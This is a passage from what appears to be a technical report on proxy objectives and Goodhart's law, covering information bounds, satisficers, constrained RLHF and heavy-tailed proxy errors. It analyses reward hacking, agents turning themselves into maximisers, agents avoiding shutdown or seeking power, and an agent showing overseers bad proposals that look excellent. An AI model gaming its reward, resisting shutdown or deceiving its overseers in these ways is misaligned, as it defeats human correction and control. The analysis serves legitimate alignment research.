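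The agent picks whichever attainable outcome the proxy ranks highest. The designers had to write the ranking before the draw, so it must work for a million separate groups of outcomes. In each group, a ranking written without knowing which outcomes are safe puts a safe one on top with probability b. Raising that probability to s requires at least D(s‖b) bits about which outcomes in the group are safe. Because safety is independent from one outcome to the next, information about one group is useless in another, so the designers need at least a million times D(s‖b) bits in total. They can't save bits by ranking some groups very well and neglecting others, because each further increase in the probability of a safe outcome takes more bits than the last.

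The full proof uses the proxy's own ranking instead of the groups. No outcome can occur with an average probability above a, so the agent's expected true score can't exceed the average true score of the proxy's top 1/a outcomes. The whole list therefore has to be good, and Marklund and colleagues describe it as a contingency plan in which the agent works down a list of safe outcomes until it reaches one it can bring about.

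### From 2 bits to 0.3 terabytes

Take a safety threshold of 0.5, a primordial term b of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

D(0.5‖0.01) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Almost all of this comes from attainability, as the table shows for the same s and b.

| Attainability a | Least information the proxy needs |
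|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes |

The other factor changes slowly. If b falls from 0.01 to one in a million, D(s‖b) rises only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits.

If the designers send the agent everything it will know about U in a fixed-length message, the message must contain at least I(U;V) bits, the mutual information between U and V. Allowing the length to vary reduces the minimum average length by only about 23 bits out of 2.3 million.

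Whether 0.3 megabytes is a lot depends on whether the message includes only human labels or also the text a model has learned from. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports using 60,000 human labels to train a language model to summarise text. If each label picks one of four candidate texts, it conveys at most two bits, so the whole set conveys at most 120,000 bits, about a twentieth of the requirement. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, which also contains information about what people value. At an attainability of one in a million, the requirement looks demanding but not prohibitive.

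Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive for their coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The number of outcomes is a guess and concerns attainability. The terabyte figure is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because D(s‖b) depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. For D(s‖b) to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be around 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if outcomes are complete sensor histories, nearly all of which are meaningless noise. But at that level of detail, it is very hard to believe that two nearly identical histories have unrelated values, as Theorem 1 assumes.

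### If outcomes resemble one another

Theorem 1 assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. Learning that one blackout is bad would then reveal nothing about another that began a second later. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell share a true score, and the scores of different cells are independent. The agent knows the cells, so it can generalise perfectly within each one but not at all between them.

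The bound has the same form as before, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. This can greatly reduce the minimum. Suppose that each policy leads to one definite outcome, that each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that each cell contains a million outcomes. The chance that at least one outcome in a given cell is attainable is then about 63 per cent, so the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

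Marklund and colleagues expect the reduction to be much smaller in practice, because similar outcomes are usually attainable in the same circumstances. If the agent can't reach one outcome in a cell, it probably can't reach the others. In the extreme case, a cell is exactly as hard to reach as any outcome in it, and generalisation gives no reduction.

This argument is persuasive if each cell contains physically similar outcomes, but less so if people's values are coarse. For example, an electricity company may care mainly about whether the lights stay on, and at least one of the countless unrelated ways to keep them on will nearly always be available. A known default has a similar effect. If the designers can describe the results of doing nothing as one cell, and the agent can always do nothing, then a is 1 and the bound is 2.3 bits. A proxy that scored that cell highest would preserve the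 contemporary value but achieve nothing more. The bound therefore depends on how many separate things people care about and how often each is unattainable, and nobody has measured either quantity.

### If the environment or later feedback is informative

Both theorems also assume that the true objective is independent of which outcome distributions are attainable, so an attainable outcome is no more likely to be good than any other conceivable outcome. But people have spent thousands of years making good outcomes easier to reach, for example by building roads and hospitals. If this has made attainable outcomes better than average, neither theorem applies as it stands.

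In the special case, most outcomes are unsafe, but an uninformed policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. Marklund and colleagues arrange this by having the environment match safe policies with safe outcomes. An agent that knows such an environment could learn something about U, because ordinary behaviour there is unusually likely to have good results. Their agent has this evidence but doesn't use it, because it maximises a V that the designers fixed beforehand.

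The argument's most important premise may be that the proxy is fixed. If the designers in the lottery could write their ranking after the draw, they would need to rank only the outcomes with the winning label, and the same argument would require 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues accept that updating the proxy as the agent works should do better than specifying it once. The designers could give feedback on what the agent does, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from the environment what the designers want. Armstrong's robot used this kind of feedback, revising its estimate of how many objects people value each time they corrected it.

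The saving depends on the designers being able to judge the options the agent presents. An agent that has rewritten a simulator might show them a bad proposal that looks excellent. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when continual updating prevents catastrophe.

### A weak proxy under light pressure

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that doesn't maximise the proxy fully. The agent starts from P₀, an even spread over the best uninformed policies. It then chooses the distribution over policies P that maximises

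λ × (expected proxy score under P) − (KL divergence of P from P₀).

The solution gives each policy π a probability proportional to P₀(π) × e^{λV(π)}, where λ measures optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows P₀, and as λ grows it concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy scores.

According to the theorem, for any amount of information K above zero, there is a proxy with I(U;V) ≤ K and a pressure λ > 0 at which the agent beats the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true scores. The proof uses the proxy V = ηU + noise, where η is a small positive number and the noise is independent of U. Shrinking η makes the information as small as the designers like. When λ rises slightly above zero, the noise helps bad policies as often as good ones, so its effects cancel on average. This leaves an improvement at a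 rate of η times the average variance of the true scores under P₀, which is positive whenever those scores differ.

An invented example shows both the gain and the danger of using a proxy. Suppose that all policies look equally good at first. One in 1,000 is an exploit with true utility U = 0 and proxy value V = 10. Half of the rest are good policies with U = 0.6 and V = 1, and the other half are poor ones with U = 0.4 and V = 0.

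| Pressure λ | Average true score | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.507 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.472 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.042 | 92% |

A little pressure helps because the agent moves from poor policies to good ones faster than it finds exploits. Then e^{10λ} takes over.

The theorem establishes that some improvement exists for some proxy, but not that it is large. In the example, the best possible gain is under 0.01. This is a weaker result than Marklund and colleagues suggest when they write that constraining capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes. The theorem also doesn't show designers how to find the right λ. In the example, they would need to know how common the exploits are and how high they score, which they don't know about a proxy they can't check.

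### Why enough information may not be enough

These bounds are minimums, and a proxy can exceed all of them and still be disastrous. For example, if V = −U, anyone who knows the proxy knows the true objective exactly, so I(U;V) is as large as it can be, but an agent that maximises the proxy picks the policy with the lowest true score. The inequality from Russo and Zou is consistent with this because it limits the change in the true score to σ√(2I) in either direction. Marklund and colleagues note that maximising −U would typically be far worse than maximising an uninformed reward function.

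The proxy V = −U fails because the agent obeys it literally. An agent that treated V as evidence about U would infer that U = −V and maximise U. In the model behind Theorem 1, replacing the proxy with the best estimate of U given the proxy never lowers the expected true score. The theorem's minimum therefore applies even to an agent that interprets its proxy perfectly, and a literal maximiser may need far more information.

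A nearly complete proxy can still fail to help an agent that interprets it perfectly. Suppose the agent initially considers U and −U equally likely, and someone tosses a coin to set V to U or −U without revealing which. V is then missing at most one bit of the information needed to determine U. But after seeing V, the agent's best estimate of the true score is still zero for every policy.

Something close to V = −U has happened by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug that occurred while OpenAI was training the language model GPT-2 on a reward learned from human judgements. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from the original model's language, and the output remained fluent.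 Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. A reward with no information about people's preferences would have been very unlikely to favour the text that raters had been told to rate so low.

A proxy can also mislead without any reversal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy has one error. It gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which matters only as a step towards the real one. The agent can collect this reward indefinitely by staying where it is. Staying earns more proxy reward on average than trying to reach the real goal, so the agent stays.

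In one model from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), a proxy that is wrong about a single state of the world can lead to the worst possible result. The model has a finite number of states, each with a true score between 0 and 1, and a sufficiently powerful agent ends up in whichever state its proxy scores highest. A single error can be enough if the true scores are not all equal and no state has a perfect score of 1. If some states are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about all of them and one more to lead to the worst result.

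Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. The true score is 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because they then crash. A proxy that is right about the three states without a crash but gives the crash a score of 1 makes the agent crash the trains. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, and a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still cause a crash.

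This result shows that such a proxy can exist, not that training is likely to produce one. If the single error fell on a random state of the two-switch junction and replaced its score with a random number between 0 and 1, the agent would crash the trains only one time in 40. Larger junctions are riskier. With 20 switches, an error rate of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 wrong settings. If the best true score is still 0.9, at least one wrong setting will almost certainly have a higher proxy score, and the agent will choose it whether or not it is safe.

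## Does it help to settle for "good enough" on the proxy?

Most of the policies that a satisficer would accept may be harmless, even if π* is disastrous. But a floor on V doesn't determine which of them the agent follows, so the protection depends mostly on how that policy is selected.

### One floor, three ways to choose

As an invented example, suppose an agent can follow 1,000 policies and its designers require a proxy score of at least 5. Of the 100 policies that pass, 70 are honest and 30 are harmful, meaning their true score is below the default's. All the honest policies and 10 of the harmful ones have proxy scores between 5 and 8. The other 20 harmful policies score above 8.

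An agent that picks one of the 100 policies at random does harm 30 per cent of the time. A maximiser always does harm, because the 20 highest scores all belong to harmful policies, so the floor is an improvement. Picking at random may still be worse than doing nothing. If an honest policy is worth 6.5 more than the default on average, the random choice beats the default only if a harmful policy is worse than the default by less than about 15, since 0.7 × 6.5 ≈ 0.3 × 15.

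The chance that a random choice does harm also depends on how the designers count policies. If each harmful policy can start at any of ten hours and the designers list each start time separately, the list contains 300 harmful policies and 70 honest ones. A random choice then does harm 81 per cent of the time. Weighting the draw by how often a trusted policy takes each action would avoid this dependence on how policies are counted.

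Designers seldom want a random choice anyway. They usually have a second objective, such as low cost or speed, and they can introduce it without noticing. In the comments on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), one reader complained that a satisficer is not well defined until someone specifies how it chooses between two ways of meeting its goal. Another reader took the term to mean an agent that works until it meets the criterion and then stops, preferably soon. The first replied that such an agent minimises time.

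If every harmful policy takes less effort than every honest one, an agent that minimises effort always does harm. This can easily happen, because cheating often saves work. But the harmful policies don't need to take much less effort. Suppose the agent chooses among 70 honest policies, each equally likely to take any amount of effort from 2 to 10, and 30 harmful ones, each equally likely to take any amount from 1 to 10. The averages are 6 and 5.5. The chance that at least one harmful policy takes less than 2, and so less than every honest policy, is 1 − (8/9)³⁰, or about 97 per cent. Overall, the agent does harm 98 per cent of the time. Picking the policy that takes the least effort out of 100 is itself strong optimisation, so the extremes of effort matter much more than the averages.

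Designers who have no idea how the agent will choose, or who suspect that its aims oppose theirs, may prefer to assume the worst case, in which it picks the acceptable policy with the lowest true score. Under that assumption, having one harmful policy among the 100 is as bad as having 30.

A cap at 8 removes the 20 policies with the highest scores, all of them harmful. Eighty policies remain, of which ten are harmful.

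| How the agent chooses | Harmful with a floor at 5 | Harmful with a floor at 5 and a cap at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 12.5% |
| Cheapest, if cost is unrelated to harm | 30% | 12.5% |
| Cheapest, if harmful policies cost slightly less on average | 98% | 73% |
| Cheapest, if every harmful policy is cheaper than every honest one | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest true score | 100% | 100% |

The cap more than halves the risk from a random choice, but it does not reduce the risk from an agent that minimises cost if the ten remaining harmful policies are still the cheapest. Capping the score without excluding any policies would backfire, because the 20 harmful policies that score above 8 would then tie for best.

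### A cap derived from an assumption

A reader of *All I know is Goodhart* pointed out that one failure reveals little about other exploits, and suggested fixing this by assuming that the default beats every policy that does "too well" on V.

The comment prints this as E(U|π0) > E(W|π), with the error on the right, which is apparently a slip. Since W = U − V, that inequality says only that U(π) is less than U(π0) + V(π). A policy with a proxy score of 10 could then be almost 10 better than the default. The reader presumably meant

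E(U|π0) > E(U|π) for every π with V(π) > c,

where c is the score above which a policy does too well.

An agent that wants a high U and believes this assumption will never follow a policy that scores above c, because it expects the default to be better. The assumption therefore works as a cap at c, but it doesn't restrict the choice among policies below c. If the agent's prior is symmetric and the errors are independent, each of those policies still has an expected true score equal to its proxy score, so the agent picks the policy with the highest V that the cap allows. With c = 8 in the example, this policy scores just under 8. If honest and harmful policies are spread evenly between 5 and 8, it is harmful 12.5 per cent of the time.

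This seems largely to restate satisficing, since the designers could forbid scores above c without mentioning W. But the resulting agent goes as close to the cap as it can, whereas a satisficer may stop anywhere above its floor.

The assumption is also far stronger than the single fact it extends. Suppose the designers know that the default is worth 0, the 20 policies above the cap each score 9.5, and the errors in those scores are independent with a standard deviation of 5. Each policy then has a 2.9 per cent chance of being worse than the default, so learning that it is worse provides 5.1 bits of information. Learning this about all 20 provides about 102 bits. Designers who make the assumption are therefore claiming to know something that is almost impossible under the agent's prior. They could still be right, for example because very high scores all have the same cause. But then the errors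 are not independent, and it would be better to tell the agent about the cause.

If the default's value is uncertain too, the agent may do nothing, as in the earlier example with normal errors. If the default has a proxy score of 0 and the same standard deviation of 5, its estimated true score rises to about 17 once the agent learns that the default beats all 20 policies, while no policy below the cap has an expected true score above 8.

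### Finding the threshold by measurement

Designers need a reason to choose one value of c over another, and sometimes they know the highest score that honest work can reach. The nail factory has enough steel of its own to bring the district's count to 1,500 with ordinary nails, so any higher count means the factory is doing something else. A cap at 1,500 would rule out the headless pins and both large orders of rods, but the factory could still make a smaller batch of rods and store the rest of the metal.

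When nobody knows how high a proxy score honest work can reach, designers can measure the true objective at various proxy scores and see where it starts to fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-2 in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using a reward model learned from human judgements.

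The task was to continue everyday conversations, and the model received two rewards. One measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Human ratings were too expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other measures of text quality and variety as the true objective. When they trained models on one reward at a time, the true score rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

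They also found that the proxy point for one reward depends on the other reward. When they fitted a surface to the true score as a function of both rewards, it did not peak at the proxy points found for each reward separately. A designer who measured a safe cap for each reward alone would therefore have set the wrong caps for the pair.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained models under several kinds of constraint:

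- Targets only: find any policy whose rewards equal their proxy points.
- Floors: reach the proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original model.
- Caps: maximise the rewards without exceeding the proxy points.
- Targets and closeness: make each reward equal its proxy point while staying as close as possible to the original model.

The second and fourth versions use closeness to the original model as the second objective for choosing among acceptable policies. This is probably much safer than using low cost, since the original model wasn't optimized to exploit either reward.

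Training enforces these limits with a weight on each reward, called a Lagrange multiplier. With a floor, the weight grows while the reward is below the floor and shrinks once the reward is above it. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that if the weight shrinks to zero, the reward may keep rising past its proxy point as a side effect of training on the other reward. Targets avoid this because they also push down a reward that is too high.

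The experiments improved the true score, but Moskovitz and colleagues used the true objective to set the thresholds. They queried it throughout training, either over several complete runs or in a single run that adjusted the thresholds along the way. Designers with that much access to the true objective could instead stop training when the true score starts to fall. The argument for separate thresholds is that different rewards reach their proxy points at different times, so no single stopping time suits them all.

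Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the fourth version on larger models. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement, and three smaller ones, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, as proxies. They ran unconstrained training several times, noted where the true score began to fall, and used the most conservative of those points as the threshold.

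The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the true score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to show when over-optimisation begins. Any constraint that keeps V within a band has this weakness, because training can move between policies with very different true scores without leaving the band.

They attribute this to the proxy becoming unreliable on text unlike its training data. They split the model's answers according to whether they contained any token (a word or part of a word) that the reward model's data did not support. The proxy agreed with the stand-in for human judgement on 75.9 per cent of comparisons between supported answers, but only 58.1 per cent of comparisons between unsupported ones. If both outcomes of a comparison are equally likely and errors are equally common in each direction, the proxy provides about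 0.20 bits of information per comparison on supported answers and about a tenth as much, 0.02 bits, on the unsupported answers that training was moving the model towards.

Dai and colleagues therefore leave the proxy score uncapped and restrict the model to supported tokens by giving all others the lowest possible value. In their tests, this method reached the highest true score with all three proxies. The comparison isn't independent, because they ran a modified version of the competing method themselves and used another model as the judge. But the difference in accuracy is a good explanation for the result.

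### Capping harm instead of reward

Much of the later work caps a separate measure of harm without limiting the main reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Training then maximises average helpfulness, minus a penalty for straying from the original model, while keeping the average harm score at or below a threshold τ.

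The average harm score can be low even when a few answers are very harmful. If 99 per cent of answers score 0 and 1 per cent score 100, the average is only 1. Two successors change the constraint. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of harm scores.

The choice of threshold is mostly a matter of judgement. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a threshold of 1.495, chosen because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A looser threshold made the model more helpful and less harmless. Enforcing a threshold can take little compute. The final stage of training took 20 steps of 16 examples each, less than an hour, starting from a model already trained with a fixed weight on harm. But learned models scored both helpfulness and harmlessness,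 so 1.495 is a cap on a proxy for harm, and the tests don't show how much real harm it permits.

There is also a gap between the theory and the model people actually use. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the usual guarantees hold only for an average over the successive versions of the model during training, and that nobody can sensibly average the parameters of large models. It uses a penalty that applies only when the expected harm score exceeds the threshold, and proves that the remaining violation is bounded. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the final version of the model. Both papers address whether training respects the threshold, not whether the threshold is in the right place.

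### When a satisficer becomes a maximiser

A floor may also fail because the agent stops being a satisficer. Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its target. In this report's terms, where the agent's own score is V, his premise is that

E(V | a maximiser of V exists) ≥ E(V | a satisficer of V exists).

Unlike a maximiser, a satisficer doesn't always make the decision with the highest expected score. But if it has a complicated plan for reaching its target, it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the plan to that. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers manage to forbid every variant of this move. He makes an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers.

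A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, who wants an expected score of at least 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expected score before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected score to (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meets her target.

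The example depends on Sally judging each decision separately. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this as support, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. But another commenter noted that it does so only when it must to reach the threshold. If several strategies pass, as they would with a target of 8.5, the original tie-breaking rule still applies, and Sally could accept or refuse the 9.

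Readers also asked why a satisficer that already meets its target would change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would also meet the target. This makes the change permissible, which is a weaker claim than the title of his post suggests. How often the agent makes the change depends on how it chooses among acceptable policies. An agent that wants the least effort may well become a maximiser if rewriting itself is easy and planning is hard, while an agent that picks at random might rarely do so. The argument therefore doesn't establish that satisficers are in general as dangerous as maximisers, though a designer who can't say how the agent chooses has no good answer to it.

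Much of the disagreement was about definitions. Armstrong's satisficer sets a target for the expected score, so with a target of 9 it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which is worth 10 on average. An agent that maximises the expected value of the score capped at 9 would refuse that gamble and make 9 paperclips. Armstrong replied that this second agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded score. He thought it might obsessively count its paperclips, because more certainty always raises its expected score a little.

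### Power and the height of the floor

A satisficer could be dangerous without rewriting itself. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many ways of making decisions lead to power-seeking for most objectives, where power means being able to bring about many different outcomes. The proof requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning that changing the objective redirects it to other outcomes. The result covers satisficers, formalized as agents that pick at random among the outcomes whose expected score passes a threshold.

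Suppose an agent can bring about 1,000 final outcomes. In one, it lets people switch it off at the start, and the other 999 require it to stay on. Take any 1,000 scores and assign them to the outcomes in every possible order. If the floor admits 100 scores, the "off" outcome passes in a tenth of these orders, and the agent then picks it one time in 100. Across all orders, the agent lets people switch it off one time in 1,000. This rate doesn't depend on the height of the floor. A floor that admits 500 scores gives 1/2 × 1/500, which is also one in 1,000, and maximisation gives the same rate.

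This assumes that the agent chooses among outcomes and is competent enough to reach the one it picks. A robot that merely moves its limbs at random doesn't gain power. The calculation's most doubtful premise is that every assignment of scores is equally relevant, since designers don't assign scores at random. If they know enough to give low scores to most outcomes that require power, a count across all possible assignments is weak evidence about their agent. But designers who knew that much about which outcomes are bad would have less need for a floor.

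Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises the different objection that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He is examining an earlier theorem about optimal agents, but expects many of his points to apply to its successors.

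The point about degree also applies to the example, where an agent that stays on for an extra hour counts the same as one that takes over the world. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. The comparison with the bank robber is less reassuring, because Thorstad has other values that hold him back, while an agent that only has to reach a floor on V has no other values unless its designers supply them.

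### Choosing by explicit safety criteria

In aspiration-based designs, the agent receives a target for the expected value of some quantity and uses explicit safety criteria to choose among the many policies that meet it. In the basic version, the expected value must equal the target, whereas a satisficer only has to reach its target and is still free to maximise.

The target alone gives almost no protection. The nail factory's agent could average exactly 1,500 pieces by buying all the metal in the district, then cutting it into 10,000 rods with 15 per cent probability and storing it otherwise. Either way, the district would have no nails. Researchers who work on these designs similarly warn that an agent that has to restore the average global temperature could hit the target on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

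Their algorithm avoids such extremes by working step by step. The agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect after each action. It then picks one action whose expected total can be at or below the target and another whose expected total can be at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. After seeing what happens, it sets a new target for the remaining steps. If its model of the world is correct and the original target is feasible, the method hits the target on average. The agent also never has to search through complete policies, which would be hopeless in most environments, since two actions in each of 100 situations already give 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

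The safety criteria apply to the choice of the two actions. One possible criterion is low variability, which would rule out the gamble with the 10,000 rods. But it would allow the agent to buy all the metal, cut exactly 1,500 rods and store the rest, because that plan has no variability. A criterion that limits how much the agent changes its surroundings, or how much control it gains over them, would exclude that plan too. Researchers have proposed measures of both, though some are hard to compute in realistic environments.

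This also answers part of the argument from retargetability. In that argument, the agent chooses at random among outcomes that pass a threshold, whereas an aspiration-based agent chooses by criteria unrelated to the task's score. If those criteria penalise gaining power, shuffling the scores no longer makes the agent gain power in nearly every case.

One critic objected that the danger comes from conflict between goals, not from maximisation. An agent whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips may still decide that people are likely to interfere and that removing them is the surest way to finish. The researchers replied that such an agent should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps with a human jury to approve its plans. They present aspirations as one part of a safe design and don't claim that the other parts exist.

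If a safety criterion replaces cost in the example with 1,000 policies, the sensitivity to extremes can work in the designers' favour. Suppose the criterion gives each honest policy a danger rating anywhere from 1 to 10 and each harmful one a rating from 2 to 10. An agent that picks the lowest-rated policy above the floor does harm only about one time in 13,000. But the rating is itself a proxy, and the agent is minimising it. If a gap in the criterion gives just one of the 30 harmful policies a rating of 0, the agent picks that policy every time.

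## What if the proxy is rarely wrong, but then by a great deal?

Designers can try to get better work from a satisficer by raising the minimum proxy score it must reach. If the proxy's very large errors are rare enough, the policies that pass keep improving however high the minimum is set. But if such errors are a little more common, almost all the policies that meet a high minimum have proxy scores far above their true value.

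### Normal errors

Suppose that U and W vary independently across policies, and that both follow normal distributions around zero, with standard deviations σ_U and σ_W. The expected true score of a policy with proxy score t is then

E(U | V = t) = t × σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_W²).

The fraction is the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from real differences in U. With σ_U = 3 and σ_W = 4, it is 9/25, so each extra point on the proxy adds 0.36 points to the true score on average. A floor at t also admits policies that score above t, so the averages are slightly higher than the formula gives for t.

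| Floor t | Share of policies that pass | Average V | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 16% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 11.9 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 0.13% | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.003% | 21.1 | 7.6 |

This is a poor proxy, since nearly two thirds of its variance is error, yet raising the floor always helps. *Constructing Goodhart* repeats one reader's explanation that if the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, the policy with the highest proxy score will tend to have both a lucky error and a high true score.

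### Rare but enormous errors

The next example, also with invented figures, uses a proxy that looks far better. U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V equals U for 999 policies in 1,000. For the remaining policy, the proxy score is too high by more than x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1.

| Floor t | Average U if the proxy were perfect | Average U with the rare errors | Share of passing policies that the proxy overrates |
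|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.37 | 2.35 | 2% |
| 3 | 3.28 | 3.01 | 11% |
| 4 | 4.23 | 1.66 | 72% |
| 5 | 5.19 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 10 | 10.10 | 0.21 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 100.01 | 0.02 | nearly 100% |

A floor of 5 is worse than a floor of 0, which admits half of all policies and gives an average U of about 0.80.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, show that this pattern is general, and their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the proof. The result is easiest to state in terms of the overestimate, −W = V − U. The conditions are:

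- U and W are independent, and U has a finite mean.
- The overestimate is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of it, then P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- U has a sufficiently lighter upper tail. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(U > t) / P(−W > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E(U | V ≥ t) falls back to E(U), the average over all policies, as t goes to infinity.

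The limit of 2 in the second condition means that a very large total almost always comes from one very large draw, and there are two chances to get one. Power laws and log-normal distributions have this property, but normal distributions don't. It is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. The third condition includes the factor tᵖ because a policy with U near t adds about t to the average, so such policies must be rare enough to offset that as well.

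A high floor on the proxy stops selecting for better policies when the overestimates have a heavy tail, because far out in the tail a slightly larger overestimate is almost as likely as a smaller one. With a floor of 10, a policy with U = 2 needs an overestimate of at least 8 to pass, and a policy with U = 0 needs at least 10. If the overestimates are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the better policy is about 82 million times as likely to pass. If their tail falls as 1/x², it is only (10/8)² ≈ 1.6 times as likely, and with a floor of 100 the ratio drops to 1.04.

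The follow-up proves the opposite for light tails. If P(−W > t + 1) / P(−W > t) approaches 0 as t grows, and U is independent of W and has no upper limit, then E(U | V ≥ t) grows without limit. An exponential tail falls between the two results because that ratio stays constant. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out this case for true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the floor is above 1, raising it doesn't change the average true score, which stays at 0.90 if the average overestimate is 0.1 and at 0.58 if it is 1.

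### Catastrophic compared with what?

Thomas and Kwa call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that ending up where one started isn't a catastrophe, and that an AI company might even find the theorem reassuring. The reply conceded that the name could mislead. The name alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one skill while learning another.

Because U and W are independent, a floor on V can't lower the average of U. For any fixed value of W, it is equivalent to a floor on U, which can only raise that average or leave it unchanged.

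But the objection assumes that the average policy is harmless. That is reasonable if the policies come from ordinary human behaviour. If they cover everything a very capable agent could do, the average may be closer to what Marklund and colleagues call the primordial value. Thomas and Kwa suggest in their reply that returning to this value could mean putting the world in a random state.

### A penalty for leaving trusted behaviour

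Instead of a floor, designers can charge the agent for departing from a trusted policy. RLHF usually does this with the KL divergence. If the trusted policy produces outcome x with probability Q(x) and the agent produces it with probability P(x), then

D(P‖Q) = the sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The divergence is zero if the agent and the trusted policy behave identically, and infinite if the agent ever does something the trusted policy never does. The agent loses β points of proxy score for each nat of divergence.

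Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail. If the trusted policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then however high the target score and however small the limit on the penalty, some policy exceeds the target while staying under the limit. This result doesn't require U and W to be independent.

The proof constructs such a policy, which copies the trusted policy almost always but with probability c/t produces an outcome that scores above t. For example, suppose the trusted policy exceeds a large score t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10. Outcomes above t then average 1.5t, so the agent gains about 10/t × 1.5t = 15 points on average, whatever t is.

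| Score level t | How often the agent exceeds it | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average V | Most that average U can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55σ |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02σ |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 | 15 | 0.001σ |

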